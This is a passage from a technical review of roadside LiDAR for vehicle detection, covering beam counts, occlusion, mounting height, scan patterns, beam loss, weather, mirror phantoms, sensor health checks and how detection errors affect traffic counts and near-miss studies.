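The average centre error, which covers only the cars that the detectors found, grew in a similar way:

| Beams | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.23 / 0.31 m | 0.77 / 0.72 m | – | – |
| 32 | 0.12 / 0.16 m | 0.29 / 0.28 m | 0.98 / 0.84 m | – |
| 80 | 0.10 / 0.17 m | 0.18 / 0.22 m | 0.24 / 0.25 m | 0.25 / 0.22 m |
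| 128 | 0.11 / 0.10 m | 0.11 / 0.12 m | 0.12 / 0.15 m | 0.15 / 0.17 m |

The 32-beam sensor's error of 0.98 m is worse than it looks because the 2 m limit caps the error. Boxes placed at random within 2 m of the true centre on the ground would have an average error of 1.33 m.

With the 128-beam sensor, recall was lower near the sensor than far away, the opposite of what sparse returns would cause. The likely reason is that the parked vehicle blocked the sensor's view, since nearly half of the labelled car scans come from passes behind it. The SUV never drove behind the parked vehicle, and both detectors found the SUV in every scan within 60 m.

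With the 16-beam sensor, the detectors found only 17% and 5% of the cars at 20–40 m, but 87% and 97% of the SUVs. An SUV is taller, so it is more likely to be hit by an extra beam, but that alone doesn't seem enough to explain so large a gap. Occlusion may account for part of it.

The 80-beam and 128-beam sensors, the two densest in the study, have almost identical downward beams, so the differences between their scores give a rough idea of how much chance affects the results. At 60–80 m, CenterPoint's recall for cars was 9 points higher with 128 beams, but its recall for e-bikes was 14 points higher with 80. Differences of this size between any two sensors in the study are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

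Cui and colleagues also fitted a regression across 47 combinations of sensor, target and distance. Each additional effective beam was associated with an average IoU that was 0.18 percentage points higher for CenterPoint and 0.28 higher for SECOND, and with a centre error about 2 mm smaller. These are averages over a wide range, and going from one beam to two presumably matters far more than going from 42 to 43. Beam count had no statistically significant association with recall for either detector. However, the study had already removed the scans in which a shortage of beams would have hurt recall most, so this result doesn't show that beams are unimportant for finding cars.

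### Testing the test

The 40-point rule removed most of the difficult cases for the sparse sensors before scoring. Both sensors recorded the same set of passes, but the dataset contains 3,964 scans from the 80-beam sensor and 1,145 from the 16-beam sensor.

The effect of the missing scans on the 16-beam result can be estimated. Recall of 17.27% for CenterPoint and 4.55% for SECOND is consistent with 19 and 5 detections in 110 scans. At 10 km/h, a car spends about 14 s between 20 and 40 m from the sensor, counting both sides, or about 144 scans per pass. The number of recordings suggests four car passes per sensor, so the sensor probably made about 580 scans of a car in this range. If the roughly 470 missing scans all counted as failures, recall would be about 3% for CenterPoint and 1% for SECOND. The parked vehicle would explain some of those failures, but the 17% figure is clearly too high.

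Some of the other percentages may rest on very few scans. The 32-beam sensor's recall at 40–60 m was 66.67% and 83.33%, which is what four and five detections out of six would give.

More seriously, the reported scores seem to include scans that the detectors had trained on. The team reports using 70% of the scans for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, which leaves about 172 test scans for the 16-beam sensor. But with that sensor, both detectors had a recall of 99.58% for SUVs within 20 m, which requires at least 236 targets, since one miss among fewer would give a lower percentage.

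Even a strict 15% test set would have been too easy. There were 32 recordings, eight per sensor, apparently one for each combination of target, light and occlusion. If so, each sensor recorded the bicycle only once, and the team could have had bicycles in both training and testing only by splitting that recording. A test scan could then show the same bicycle 0.26 m from its position in a training scan.

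High recall in this study is therefore weak evidence that the detectors would work on a new street. Low recall is more informative, because the detectors failed despite these advantages, but it may also be due to less training data. The 16-beam detectors had about 800 training scans and the 80-beam detectors about 2,800, so the networks for the sparser sensors had fewer examples to learn from as well as fewer points per car. Training every network on the same number of scans would have separated the two effects.

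The task was also much simpler than detecting vehicles in traffic. The detectors searched a strip 160 m long and 6.4 m wide for one slow-moving target, and the study reports no precision, so the number of false boxes is unknown. All the detection results come from a sensor 1.5 m high, well below a normal roadside mount. The measurements of beam angles and point counts are the stronger part of the study because they do not depend on how the team trained or tested the detectors.

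### Measuring how much an obstacle hides

Datasets usually describe occlusion with a few broad labels. Cui and colleagues instead measured the share of points that an obstacle removes, which they call the occlusion ratio:

O = max(0, 1 − N_occ/N_ref)

Here N_occ is the number of points on the car when it passes behind the parked vehicle, and N_ref is the number at the same position on a clear road. A ratio of 0 means no points are lost, and 1 means all are lost. Because the two counts come from separate passes, the software first shifts the clear-road curve by up to 3 m along the road until it matches the visible part of the occluded pass. This analysis used the scans from before the 40-point cut.

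The parked vehicle stood close to the sensor, 5 m along the road and 1.25 m to the side. While it partly hid the car, the median occlusion ratio (the share of points lost) was 0.52 with 16 beams, 0.90 with 32, 0.80 with 80 and 0.78 with 128. The 16-beam sensor lost the smallest share, but it had few points to begin with. For example, a car with 60 points and a ratio of 0.52 keeps about 29, while one with 1,000 points and a ratio of 0.80 keeps 200. In the worst positions, the 16- and 32-beam sensors kept between a few points and just over ten. The 80- and 128-beam sensors sometimes kept tens or hundreds, but they also fell to single digits when the car was deeply hidden.

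The ratio is also less certain for sparse sensors. In 95% of scans, moving the clear-road curve by 0.3 m changed the ratio by at most about 8 percentage points with 16 beams and about 4 with the two densest sensors.

With all four sensors, the car came back into view 8.9 m along the road, give or take about half a metre, so more beams would not have made it visible sooner. The position of the obstacle determined when the sensor lost the car, and the beam layout determined how many points remained while the car was partly visible.

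### Raising the sensor by one metre

Cui and colleagues also measured the shadow behind a car, the stretch of road with no ground returns, with the sensors at heights of 1.5 and 2.5 m. Raising the 128-beam sensor shortened the shadow from 10.0 to 4.6 m.

The blind zone around the mount grew at the same time. Setting the car's height to zero in the earlier blind-zone formula gives the radius within which no beam reaches the ground:

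r = H/tan θ

The steepest beam of the 128-beam sensor points 24.85° below horizontal, so no beam reaches the ground within a radius of 3.2 m when the sensor is mounted at 1.5 m, or 5.4 m when it is mounted at 2.5 m. On a 5 m pole, the radius would be 10.8 m.

The extra metre hardly changed the point counts at long range, but at close range the two dense sensors lost most of their advantage. The table shows the effective beam count for a car 7.5 m away.

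| Beams | Sensor at 1.5 m | Sensor at 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 32 | 12 | 9 |
| 80 | 72 | 7 |
| 128 | 72 | 7 |

From a sensor height of 1.5 m, a car at this distance extends from the horizon to about 11° below it, so all 50 tightly packed beams hit it. From 2.5 m, the same car lies between about 8° and 18° below the horizon. The tightly packed beams pass over its roof, and only the widely spaced ones hit it.

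Tests on a right-angled bend, with the sensor near the inside of the corner, showed the same effect in the returns. Raising the sensor cut the median number of points on a turning car from 3,380 to 537 with 80 beams and from 3,248 to 611 with 128. With 32 evenly spaced beams, the median rose from 254 to 332. On a bicycle, the 32-beam sensor at 2.5 m recorded a median of 130 points and the 80-beam sensor recorded 129.

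These tests stopped at 2.5 m, but the geometry can be extended to a normal pole. The top of a 1.5 m tall car enters the packed 5° band only beyond:

r = (H − 1.5)/tan 5°

The densest beams of a level 80- or 128-beam sensor of this type would miss cars closer than 11 m if the sensor is mounted at 2.5 m, 40 m if it is at 5 m and 63 m if it is at 7 m. Such a sensor may suit an agency that wants early detection on a fast approach, but it would be a poor use of money for counting cars at a stop line.

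Tilting the sensor aims its closely spaced beams nearer to the pole on one side and higher on the other. In a 2024 field test, He and colleagues raised an 80-beam sensor from 2.0 to 4.4 m and tilted it by 9°. Recall improved for distant vehicles but fell for those within 20 m.

### A guide to the smallest adequate sensor

Cui and colleagues turned their results into a table that gives the lowest beam count adequate for each type of target and distance. A sensor qualifies if it meets two conditions:

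1. At least 70% of all the scans it recorded in that distance range have 40 or more points on the target. This count includes the scans that the team removed before scoring.
2. CenterPoint's matched boxes have an average IoU of at least 70%.

By this standard, 16 beams are enough for cars and SUVs within 20 m. Cars beyond 60 m need 128 beams, while 80 are enough for SUVs up to 80 m. Bicycles and e-bikes need at least 32 beams within 20 m and 80 beams from 20 to 60 m. No sensor met the standard for them beyond 60 m.

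Several of these recommendations depend on narrow margins. The 16-beam sensor qualified for cars within 20 m with an average IoU of 71.0%, but SECOND's boxes averaged 67.8% and would not have qualified. The 32-beam sensor fell short for cars at 20–40 m by about half a point.

The 128-beam recommendation for distant cars is also doubtful. The 80-beam sensor met the IoU condition for those cars, so it must have had too few scans with 40 points. The two sensors have nearly the same beams below the horizon, so the difference probably comes from the individual passes.

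Neither condition includes recall, so a sensor can qualify even if the detector misses many vehicles. Cui and colleagues limit the guide to the conditions of their main test and did not recalculate it for sensors mounted higher. Given the results at 2.5 m, an agency with a 5 m pole should calculate the effective beam count for its own height and distances before relying on the guide.

### Scanning patterns that do not repeat

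All four of these sensors send their beams along the same rings on every rotation, so a fixed sensor leaves the same gaps in every scan. Some cheaper sensors use rotating prisms to steer the laser along a path that shifts from one scan to the next. Over a second or so, this non-repetitive pattern covers most of the field of view.

In *Which LiDAR scanning pattern is better for roadside perception* (November 2025), Qi, Zhao and colleagues compared the two types in the CARLA simulator. They mounted four virtual sensors level at the same point, 6 m above the road, and simulated a highway, a crossroads and a curve with 300 vehicles on each map. Each scene produced 5,000 scans per sensor. The team built each scan from 100 one-millisecond steps to reproduce the distortion caused by moving vehicles.

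The team trained four detectors separately for each sensor. The table gives the AP of PointPillars and PV-RCNN for vehicle footprints at an IoU threshold of 0.5, along with the team's price estimates.

| Sensor | Price | Highway | Crossroads | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 beams | $2,399 | 55% / 58% | 31% / 40% | 58% / 64% |
| 64 beams | $6,425 | 84% / 87% | 60% / 71% | 82% / 93% |
| 128 beams | $24,000 | 92% / 93% | 78% / 77% | 87% / 95% |
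| Non-repetitive (Livox Avia) | $2,079 | 91% / 93% | 84% / 79% | 94% / 94% |

With these two detectors, the cheapest sensor roughly matched the most expensive one. The gap was wider with DSVT, a transformer, which scored 84% on the highway with the 128-beam sensor and 72% with the non-repetitive one. Beyond 90 m on the highway, the non-repetitive sensor got about twice as many points per vehicle as the others. Its scan pattern is densest in the middle, which faces the horizon, where distant vehicles are, when the sensor is level.

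However, Qi and colleagues scored each sensor only on vehicles that had returned points to it, so a vehicle that the 16-beam sensor missed completely did not lower its score. They also scored the Avia only within its 77° horizontal field of view. Covering a whole intersection would take about five Avias, which would cost roughly $10,400. That is still less than half the price of the 128-beam sensor, not counting the cost of mounting and aligning the extra units.

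The simulated 128-beam sensor may also have been weaker than the real one. It represents the Ruby Plus, the same model Cui and colleagues measured in Chengdu. The real sensor's beams are 0.1° apart near the horizon. CARLA's published source code for one of its LiDAR models spaces the beams evenly, which would put them about 0.32° apart over a 40° field of view. Qi and colleagues mention setting the field of view and the number of points per second, but not individual beam angles. If they used even spacing, the real sensor would put about three times as many beams on a distant car as the simulated one, enough to reverse the Avia's advantage beyond 90 m.

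A test with real sensors from the same university gave a more mixed result. For *Bench-RNR*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) installed a 128-beam sensor and two Avias 19.25 m up a building overlooking a car park in Shanghai. They recorded 5,445 scans of a car with satellite positioning accurate to about 1 cm. The car typically returned about 1,100 points to the 128-beam sensor and 150 to the two Avias combined.

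When the software fitted a detailed scan of the same car to the points, the average position error was 6.8 cm with the 128-beam sensor and 6.9 cm with the Avias. PV-RCNN, which had no such template, had errors of about 16 cm with both, but it missed the car in 6.0% of the 128-beam scans and 12.3% of the Avia scans. Its position errors don't reflect these misses because they cover only the scans in which it found the car.

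PV-RCNN was trained on DAIR-V2X-I, which uses a different kind of sensor, so training on Avia scans might reduce the misses. Software can fill the gaps in a non-repetitive pattern by combining several scans, but this works best when nothing moves. The car averaged only 4.8 km/h. At 50 km/h, half a second of combined scans would smear a car over an extra 7 m unless the software first corrected for its motion.

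Background filters may also work less well with a shifting scan pattern. In the low-cost sensor test in Seoul, filtering improved SECOND's results far less with the Livox MID-360, whose scan pattern doesn't repeat, than with a 16-beam sensor. Because the MID-360's pulses land in new places each time, they hit any one of the filter's small cubes less often, so the filter may have removed less of the background.

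## Dirt, weather, failed beams and misleading reflections

The beam and point counts so far describe a clean, working LiDAR in clear air. A sensor on a pole also has to keep working through storms, road salt and years of wear. Each kind of fault leaves its own pattern in the point cloud:

| Fault | Effect on the points |
|---|---|
| Rain or fog | Returns get dimmer, dark and distant surfaces drop out, and droplets near the sensor add false points |
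| Mud, ice or water on the cover | A patch of neighbouring directions goes dim or blank |
| A failed laser or receiver | One ring of points disappears |
| Mirrors, glass and standing water | Copies of real objects appear in the wrong place, and some real surfaces return nothing |
| A loose or twisted mount | All the points shift together |

*Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* names vibration and temperature changes as causes of misalignment.

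Dirt is a particular problem for a fixed sensor. If the cover is 4 cm from the centre of rotation, a spot of mud 1 cm wide blocks about 14° of the circle, or 10 m of road at a range of 40 m. The blocked area shifts as a car drives, but a sensor on a pole misses the same 10 m until someone cleans the cover or rain washes it.

### Deleting beams from recorded scans

In May 2026, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of Emerging Sensing and AI/ML Technologies*, published the most detailed of these tests on missing beams. The team, at the City College of New York, took six detectors already trained on complete scans and ran them on scans with some of the beams deleted:

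1. Choose the number of beams to delete, in steps of 4 for KITTI's 64-beam scans and 2 for the 32-beam scans of nuScenes, up to half.
2. Pick that many beams at random and delete their points.
3. Run the detectors without retraining them, and score the results.
4. Repeat with new random choices, 100 times on KITTI and 10 times on nuScenes, and average the scores.

Repeating the test matters because the result depends heavily on which beams are missing. In ten runs with half the beams deleted, PV-RCNN's orientation score for cars varied by about 20 percentage points.

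The table gives the average AP on KITTI at the moderate difficulty level.

| Target and detector | All 64 beams | 4 deleted | 12 deleted | 32 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, PV-RCNN | 84.4% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 62.5% |
| Cars, PointPillars | 78.4% | 77.1% | 73.4% | 52.9% |
| Cyclists, PV-RCNN | 69.7% | 67.2% | 60.0% | 28.5% |
| Pedestrians, PV-RCNN | 55.2% | 52.6% | 46.7% | 21.2% |

Losing adjacent beams did more damage than losing scattered ones. With 16 beams deleted, SECOND's orientation score for cyclists fell by about 15 points more when the missing beams were next to each other. A block of missing beams can remove a cyclist's whole upper body, whereas scattered losses thin out the points from top to bottom. Mud and ice block adjacent beams, so a dirty cover probably does more harm than losing the same number of beams to worn-out lasers.

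The simulation simplifies dirt by deleting points all the way round the sensor. A real patch of mud usually blocks only some directions, so the average score could stay high even when the sensor gets no data from one approach to the intersection.

### Is car detection stable?

In Li and colleagues' tests on KITTI, deleting half the beams lowered the four detectors' AP for cars by 20 to 26 points, or a quarter to a third of their original scores. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that car detection remains relatively stable up to a 50% loss of beams.

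The conclusion fits a different measure better. Average orientation similarity (AOS) gives each detection a score based on the error Δθ in its heading:

s = (1 + cos Δθ)/2

A box turned 30° from the car's true heading still scores 0.93 on average orientation similarity (AOS). KITTI also matches boxes for this measure in the camera image, so a box at the wrong distance can count as correct. SECOND's AOS for easy cars fell by less than 20% with half the beams missing. The detector still detected cars and roughly which way they pointed, but it placed fewer 3D boxes accurately.

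The advice on choosing a detector also changes when the targets are vehicles. Li and colleagues suggest PointPillars where maintenance is infrequent, because its scores for pedestrians and cyclists declined more slowly in relative terms. But its score for cars fell by 33%, the largest drop of the four detectors, compared with 25% for PartA2.

### The 20% maintenance threshold

The main practical recommendation is to service a roadside LiDAR once it has lost about 20% of its beams. Li and colleagues report that detection is relatively stable up to that point and then deteriorates rapidly.

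The losses speed up as more beams are deleted. PV-RCNN's score for pedestrians fell by about 0.7 points per beam over the first 12 beams and 1.3 points per beam over the next 20. The team's table for KITTI has no results between 12 deleted beams (19%) and 32 (50%), so it cannot show where the faster decline begins. Performance below the threshold is not especially stable, since PV-RCNN had already lost 8 points for pedestrians and 10 for cyclists with 12 beams deleted.

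A maintenance threshold also depends on how many missed road users are acceptable, and the study sets no such limit. Li and colleagues argue that recall suits safety work better than AP because missing someone is worse than a false alarm, but both of their results tables give AP. A more useful threshold would be the beam loss at which recall in a lane falls below the lowest acceptable level for that lane.

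All the scans in this test come from sensors on cars, so the percentage may not apply to a sensor mounted on a pole. Suppose a 16-beam sensor is 5 m above a level road, with downward beams at 1°, 3°, 5° and so on to 15°. Between about 32 and 40 m away, only the 7° beam passes through the space that a car 1.5 m tall can occupy, because the 9° beam has already reached the road and the 5° beam is still above the roof. If the 7° beam fails, the sensor loses only 6% of its beams, but a car 4.5 m long can fit entirely inside the gap and return nothing.

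A 128-beam sensor has more beams to spare, but it still matters where the loss occurs. Beams from a pole reach a car at a steeper angle than beams from a car roof, so a pole-mounted sensor relies on different beams and a different part of its cover.

Li and colleagues advise cleaning the middle and upper part of the cover first, because deleting points from that part of the scan did the most harm. But in their main tests, the software identified beams by cutting the point cloud into horizontal slices of equal height. A beam that slopes downward hits a near car higher up than a far one, so a slice of the scene does not correspond to one part of the cover. They found that using the true beam angles gave nearly the same average curves. This supports the overall trend but not the cleaning advice.

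They also suggest that buyers ask how a sensor's beams are distributed between 15° and 45° above the horizontal. On a pole-mounted sensor, those beams miss the traffic, so buyers need to know the distribution below the horizontal instead.

Some of the measured loss might be avoidable, because the detectors were trained on complete scans and the Arizona tests showed how badly a detector can perform on an unfamiliar beam pattern. Training with beams deleted at random might make detectors more tolerant of missing beams. The same City College team has about 8,000 labelled scans from a 128-beam roadside sensor in New York. Repeating the beam-loss test on those scans would give much better evidence for a roadside threshold.

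### How rain and fog weaken a return

Water droplets scatter and absorb part of each pulse on the way out and again on the way back. Goodin, Carruth and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Influence of Rain on LIDAR in ADAS*, modelled the strength of a return from a surface at distance z:

P(z) = (ρ/z²)·e^(−2αz), α = 0.01·R^0.6

Here ρ is how strongly the surface reflects, R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, and α is the loss per metre. The team chose the two constants to fit measurements another group made with a 16-beam sensor. The sensor records a point only if P is above its detection limit.

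The fraction of the dry-weather signal that remains falls exponentially with distance. In rain of 10 mm/h, the formula gives 20% at 20 m but less than 1% at 60 m. A nearby bright surface can still produce every point after losing most of its signal, but a distant dark one disappears.

Kim, Park and Kim (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, found this pattern in artificial rain and fog on a test road. They drove a car with a 32-beam LiDAR towards panels 60 cm square and counted the points from 10 to 50 m away:

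| Panel | Result |
|---|---|
| Retroreflective film | At least 74% of the dry-weather points in all conditions |
| Aluminium and steel | No usable returns from 20 to 30 m onward in rain of 40 mm/h or fog with 50 m visibility |
| Black sheet | No points even at 10 m in rain of 20 mm/h or more |

Real cars combine these materials, so in heavy rain a dark car might return points only from its number plate and rear reflectors, too little for a detector to judge its length or heading. Light rain sometimes increased the number of returns. For example, transparent plastic at 10 m returned more points when wet, probably because droplets on its surface reflected pulses that would otherwise have passed through.

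The road test also suggests that the formula underestimates detection range, at least for metal. For a sensor rated to 200 m, the formula predicts that even a surface reflecting 90% of the light would be undetectable beyond about 31 m in rain of 20 mm/h. The aluminium panels showed no significant loss of points at 50 m in such rain. The comparison is not exact, because shiny metal facing the sensor may return more light than the diffuse surface the formula assumes.

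Fog can degrade LiDAR more than rain does. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) used a stationary 128-beam LiDAR in a test hall in Ingolstadt. It recorded about 14,000 ground points when the hall was dry, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. The fog was extremely dense, with visibility of about 8 m, and the sensor was only 0.75 m above the ground. Pulses reflected by fog close to the sensor formed a ring of false points around it. Rain also produced false points near the sensor. Goodin and colleagues had considered such points very unlikely with modern car sensors and left them out of their model.

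Detectors may be able to recover some of the vehicles they miss in fog by using more of the LiDAR's signal. A LiDAR receives a continuous echo, but its software normally keeps only the peaks. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset of complete echoes, shows that this step discards most returns from objects in dense fog. Its first version does not include results for detectors that use the complete echoes.

Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* that water drops on the outside of the sensor's cover also cause missing and dimmer points, and that the severity depends strongly on the cover's material. A sensor on a pole has no airflow from driving to blow the drops away, so they may stay longer and keep affecting the same lanes.

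### The origin of the 60% figure

Li and colleagues also state that LiDAR accuracy can drop below 60% in heavy rain, while radar stays above 95%. They add that rain of 40 to 45 mm/h cuts LiDAR range by more than 30% and the number of points by up to 45%. The evidence for these figures is much weaker than it looks, which matters because an agency might use them to choose between sensors.

They cite two studies for the LiDAR figures. *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (Kang, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) tested in a laboratory how radar signals pass through a plastic plate covered in water, dust or mud. The test with sign panels counted points and measured their brightness. Neither study measured how accurately a LiDAR system detects road users.

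The figure might come from the Ingolstadt test, which Li and colleagues cite for radar in the same passage. Ground points in that test fell from 14,000 to 8,000, or 57% of the original number. If so, the "accuracy" is actually the share of points that still came back from the floor of a test hall.

Kim and colleagues mention the 30% and 45% figures in their review of earlier work and credit them to a simulation study by Goodin and colleagues. Neither percentage appears in the study's text, so someone probably read them off its charts.

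In that simulation, a virtual car with a 64-beam LiDAR approached a concrete barrier 1 m tall and 2 m wide. Rain below 17 mm/h did not change the distance at which the software detected the barrier, and rain of 45 mm/h shortened it by only 6 m. Goodin and colleagues concluded that heavy rain was not particularly important for this simple system, and noted that natural rain rarely exceeds 25 mm/h. However, the software detected the barrier only at short range even in dry weather, so the result is weak evidence about a roadside system that has to find cars 60 or 80 m away.

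Point counts, detection range and accuracy can change by very different amounts in the same storm, so roadside tests need to measure missed vehicles directly, at known distances and rain rates. *Comparative Analysis of LiDAR and CCTV Sensor Accuracy at Signalized Intersections* compares roadside LiDAR with video cameras in varied weather. The Arizona recordings also include rain, but only at one intersection.

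Snow is harder to study because it lies on the road, changes the background and alters how people drive. When clear and snowy recordings are compared, these effects can easily be mistaken for the effect of snow on the sensor. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) addresses how to separate weather from other factors in LiDAR detection.

### Vehicles that appear behind a mirror

A flat mirror or a large window can send a pulse sideways to a car and return the echo along the same path. The sensor assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it records the total length of the path as the distance:

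d = (sensor to mirror) + (mirror to car)

If a window is 15 m from the sensor and a car is 10 m from the window, a copy of the car appears 25 m away, behind the glass. The reflection can also hide whatever is really there. Someone can create this effect deliberately, and earlier experiments with a real vehicle showed that such a phantom can make an automated car brake. Defences that detect fake laser pulses do not help, because every return comes from the sensor's own laser.

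Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, presented a software filter for such phantoms in November 2026. It works as follows:

1. Find large, flat, nearly vertical surfaces, and note which are much brighter than their surroundings.
2. Look for groups of points that appear to lie behind one of these surfaces, in directions that pass through its outline. An opaque surface should block any direct view of them.
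3. Compare their brightness with other points at a similar distance. A phantom is usually darker because its light hits the mirror twice. A mirror that reflects 40% of the light each time leaves only 16%.
4. Follow the group over several scans, and delete its points if the evidence persists.

The team tested the filter on nine recordings of a car with a 128-beam LiDAR driving past a mirror at about 8 km/h. It removed 96.3% of the phantom's points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were false. Of 22.9 million other points, it removed 483. It averaged 59 milliseconds per scan on a server processor.

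In the CARLA simulator, an automated car stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without the filter and in none with it. In five further drives with another car behind, the sudden stop caused a rear-end collision every time without the filter, and the filter prevented all five collisions.

The filter is less reliable when a phantom is brief or bright. At 35 km/h in simulation, it missed one phantom in five at each of two mirror angles, because the phantom appeared in only three scans and the filter needs four. When the phantom was twice as bright, the share of its points that the filter removed fell to 89% in the recordings and 82% in simulation. The filter also holds back suspicious points while it checks them, so they reached the driving software 0.73 s after the scan, compared with 0.13 s for the rest. If those points came from a real car, the car would be reported late, which could matter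 for a collision warning.

All these tests used a LiDAR on a vehicle and a single flat, stationary mirror. Bouferroum and colleagues did not cover mirrors that hide real objects, curved or moving reflectors, or bad weather, and they leave a dedicated test of glass façades and wet roads to future work. A roadside sensor would encounter several of these conditions, since the side of a passing bus, for example, can act as a moving mirror.

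The operator of a fixed sensor can map every large window and metal panel in view when installing it, an advantage that a passing car lacks. A phantom vehicle reflected in a shopfront appears behind the glass, outside the roadway, so a system that uses a lane map would discard it. A car reflected in a puddle appears upside down below the road surface, where a height limit can remove it.

Background subtraction alone does not reliably remove reflections. When the road is empty, the filter may store the distance to a wall reflected in a window as the background for that direction. A car that passes in front of the wall shortens the reflected path, and the filter would treat the car's reflection as a new road user. These false detections are dangerous when they appear on another part of the road, as can happen where a glass building stands on a corner between two approaches.

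### Checking the sensor against its background

Sezgin and colleagues also developed a way to rate a LiDAR sensor's condition from its own data. Their software measures the density and brightness of the points and how the nearest and farthest distances change. It then applies transparent rules to rate the sensor as good, moderate or poor for every 2 m of range. They built the rules from recordings in which they knew how well the sensor could measure a test vehicle.

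A roadside LiDAR could do this more precisely because its background stays constant, and the model from the subtraction step already contains most of the necessary data. A check could work like this:

1. On a clear, dry day with a clean cover, store the usual distance, brightness and share of returned pulses for each beam and direction.
2. Every minute, calculate the same values again, leaving out moments when a vehicle blocks the view.
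3. Compare the two sets and look at the pattern of the differences.
4. Work out which parts of the road now get too few beams, and mark them as unobserved.

A small change in the share of pulses that return would show up quickly. At ten scans a second, the sensor sends 600 pulses a minute in each direction. If 95% normally return, the count is about 570, and if a film of dirt lowers the share to 80%, it falls to about 480. Random variation would usually move the normal count by only about five if the pulses were independent.

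A single beam that fades in every direction has probably failed, while a patch that fades across neighbouring beams suggests dirt. If the distances to several walls change in a consistent way, the mount has probably moved.

Brightness can separate a dirty cover from fog. Let q be the current brightness of a background surface divided by its normal brightness. Dirt reduces every return through the same part of the cover by a factor w, while fog takes away more with distance:

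q = w·e^(−2αz)

Two surfaces at distances z₁ and z₂, seen through equally dirty parts of the cover, are enough to find both unknowns:

α = ln(q₁/q₂)/(2·(z₂ − z₁))

If walls at 20 m and 60 m both fall to 50% of their normal brightness, α is zero and the cover is blocking half the light. If the near wall falls to 50% and the far one to 12.5%, α is about 0.017 per metre and w is 1, so the cover is clean and the air is foggy. The software could then estimate the maximum distance at which a dark car would still return enough points, and shorten its warning range.

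Wet walls complicate this calculation because water changes how much light they reflect. Snow, new leaves and parked trucks also alter the background, so the software should compare many surfaces and ignore the few whose readings differ from the rest. Some sensors adjust brightness for distance before reporting it, which the operator would have to account for.

The reference scan also has to stay fixed. Many background filters keep updating their model to follow slow changes in the scene. If dirt builds up over several weeks, such a filter will come to treat the blank patch as normal, and the health check will miss it. The operator should keep the original reference and replace it only after someone has inspected and cleaned the sensor.

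## What detection errors do to traffic management and cooperative driving

A road agency can tolerate many more detection errors in a traffic count than in a system that makes a car brake. The table lists five uses of roadside LiDAR, roughly in order of how much harm an error can do.

| Use | Most harmful error | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic counts | Misses or double counts that lean one way | An analyst with video |
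| Near-miss studies | A misplaced vehicle, which can create a false near miss | A reviewer, before publication |
| Signal control | A missed vehicle at a red light | The waiting driver |
| Driver warnings | A missed vehicle | The driver, if still watching the road |
| Automated vehicles | A missed vehicle, or a false one that causes hard braking | Often nobody |

The order is approximate. A flawed near-miss study, for example, could lead a city to rebuild the wrong intersection.

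### Traffic counts

A vehicle's exact position hardly matters for traffic counts, as long as the vehicle is placed in the correct lane. Missed vehicles and false detections cause equally large errors in the count, and a random mix of the two largely cancels out in a daily total.

A consistent error does not cancel out, but an analyst can measure and correct it. If a person counts 500 vehicles in an hour of video and the LiDAR counts 460 in the same hour, dividing later LiDAR counts by 0.92 corrects the undercount, but only in similar traffic. In the freeway simulation by Zhao and colleagues, heavy traffic with many trucks hid several times as many vehicles as free-flowing traffic did, so a factor from a quiet hour would leave the rush-hour count too low.

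### Speed errors and time to collision

Crash records show where people have been hurt, but they build up slowly at any one intersection, so engineers also study near misses, which are more frequent. Li and colleagues make this argument for pedestrians and cyclists, noting that 16% of pedestrian deaths and 29% of cyclist deaths in the United States happen at intersections.

A common measure is time to collision (TTC), the gap g between two road users divided by the speed v at which it closes:

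TTC = g/v

This makes near-miss studies sensitive to small position errors. At ten scans a second, software that calculates speed from successive positions divides every position error by 0.1 s. If a car's box jumps forward by 0.2 m, the car seems to move 0.2/0.1 = 2 m/s faster than it does. The table shows the effect for a 20 m gap.

| True closing speed | True TTC | TTC with speed 2 m/s too high | TTC with speed 2 m/s too low |
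|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.0 s | 1.7 s | 2.5 s |
| 5 m/s | 4.0 s | 2.9 s | 6.7 s |
| 2 m/s | 10.0 s | 5.0 s | No collision predicted |

If a study counts every TTC below 3 s as a near miss, the error makes the harmless encounter at 5 m/s count as one. An error in the other direction can hide a real near miss. The problem is worst in slow traffic. In a stationary queue with 2 m between cars, a jump of 0.2 m gives a TTC of about 1 s.

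Jumps of this size are plausible even with good sensors. In Chengdu, the 80-beam sensor's average position error for cars was between 0.10 and 0.25 m, though errors in successive scans are often similar and partly cancel.

Software can reject some of the jumps because they imply impossible accelerations. A change of 2 m/s within 0.1 s would be 20 m/s², about twice a car's hardest braking. Measuring speed over half a second also helps, since the same jump then adds only 0.4 m/s. But the measured speed is then about a quarter of a second out of date, and a car braking at 5 m/s² slows by 1.25 m/s in that time. A study of recorded traffic can avoid this delay by using later scans as well as earlier ones, but a live warning system cannot.

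### A near-miss study in New York

False near misses can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 10,000 pairs of road users pass each other and ten of them have a near miss. If the software finds all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless pairs, it flags about 110 pairs in total, and only one in eleven is a real near miss.

In *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections*, Shang and Li used human reviewers to deal with this problem. They recorded traffic with a 128-beam LiDAR at a signalized intersection near the City College of New York. People drew boxes around the cars, trucks, pedestrians and bicycles in 8,000 scans, or about 13 minutes of data. The system works as follows:

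1. CenterPoint, trained on the labelled scans, detects the road users.
2. A tracker with a Kalman filter links the detections into tracks.
3. The software looks for tracks with sudden changes in heading or position and makes limited corrections.
4. It selects pairs of road users with a short TTC and a small separation.
5. Reviewers look at each pair in the point cloud and record whether it is a real near miss and, if not, what went wrong. The team then uses these records to improve the earlier steps.

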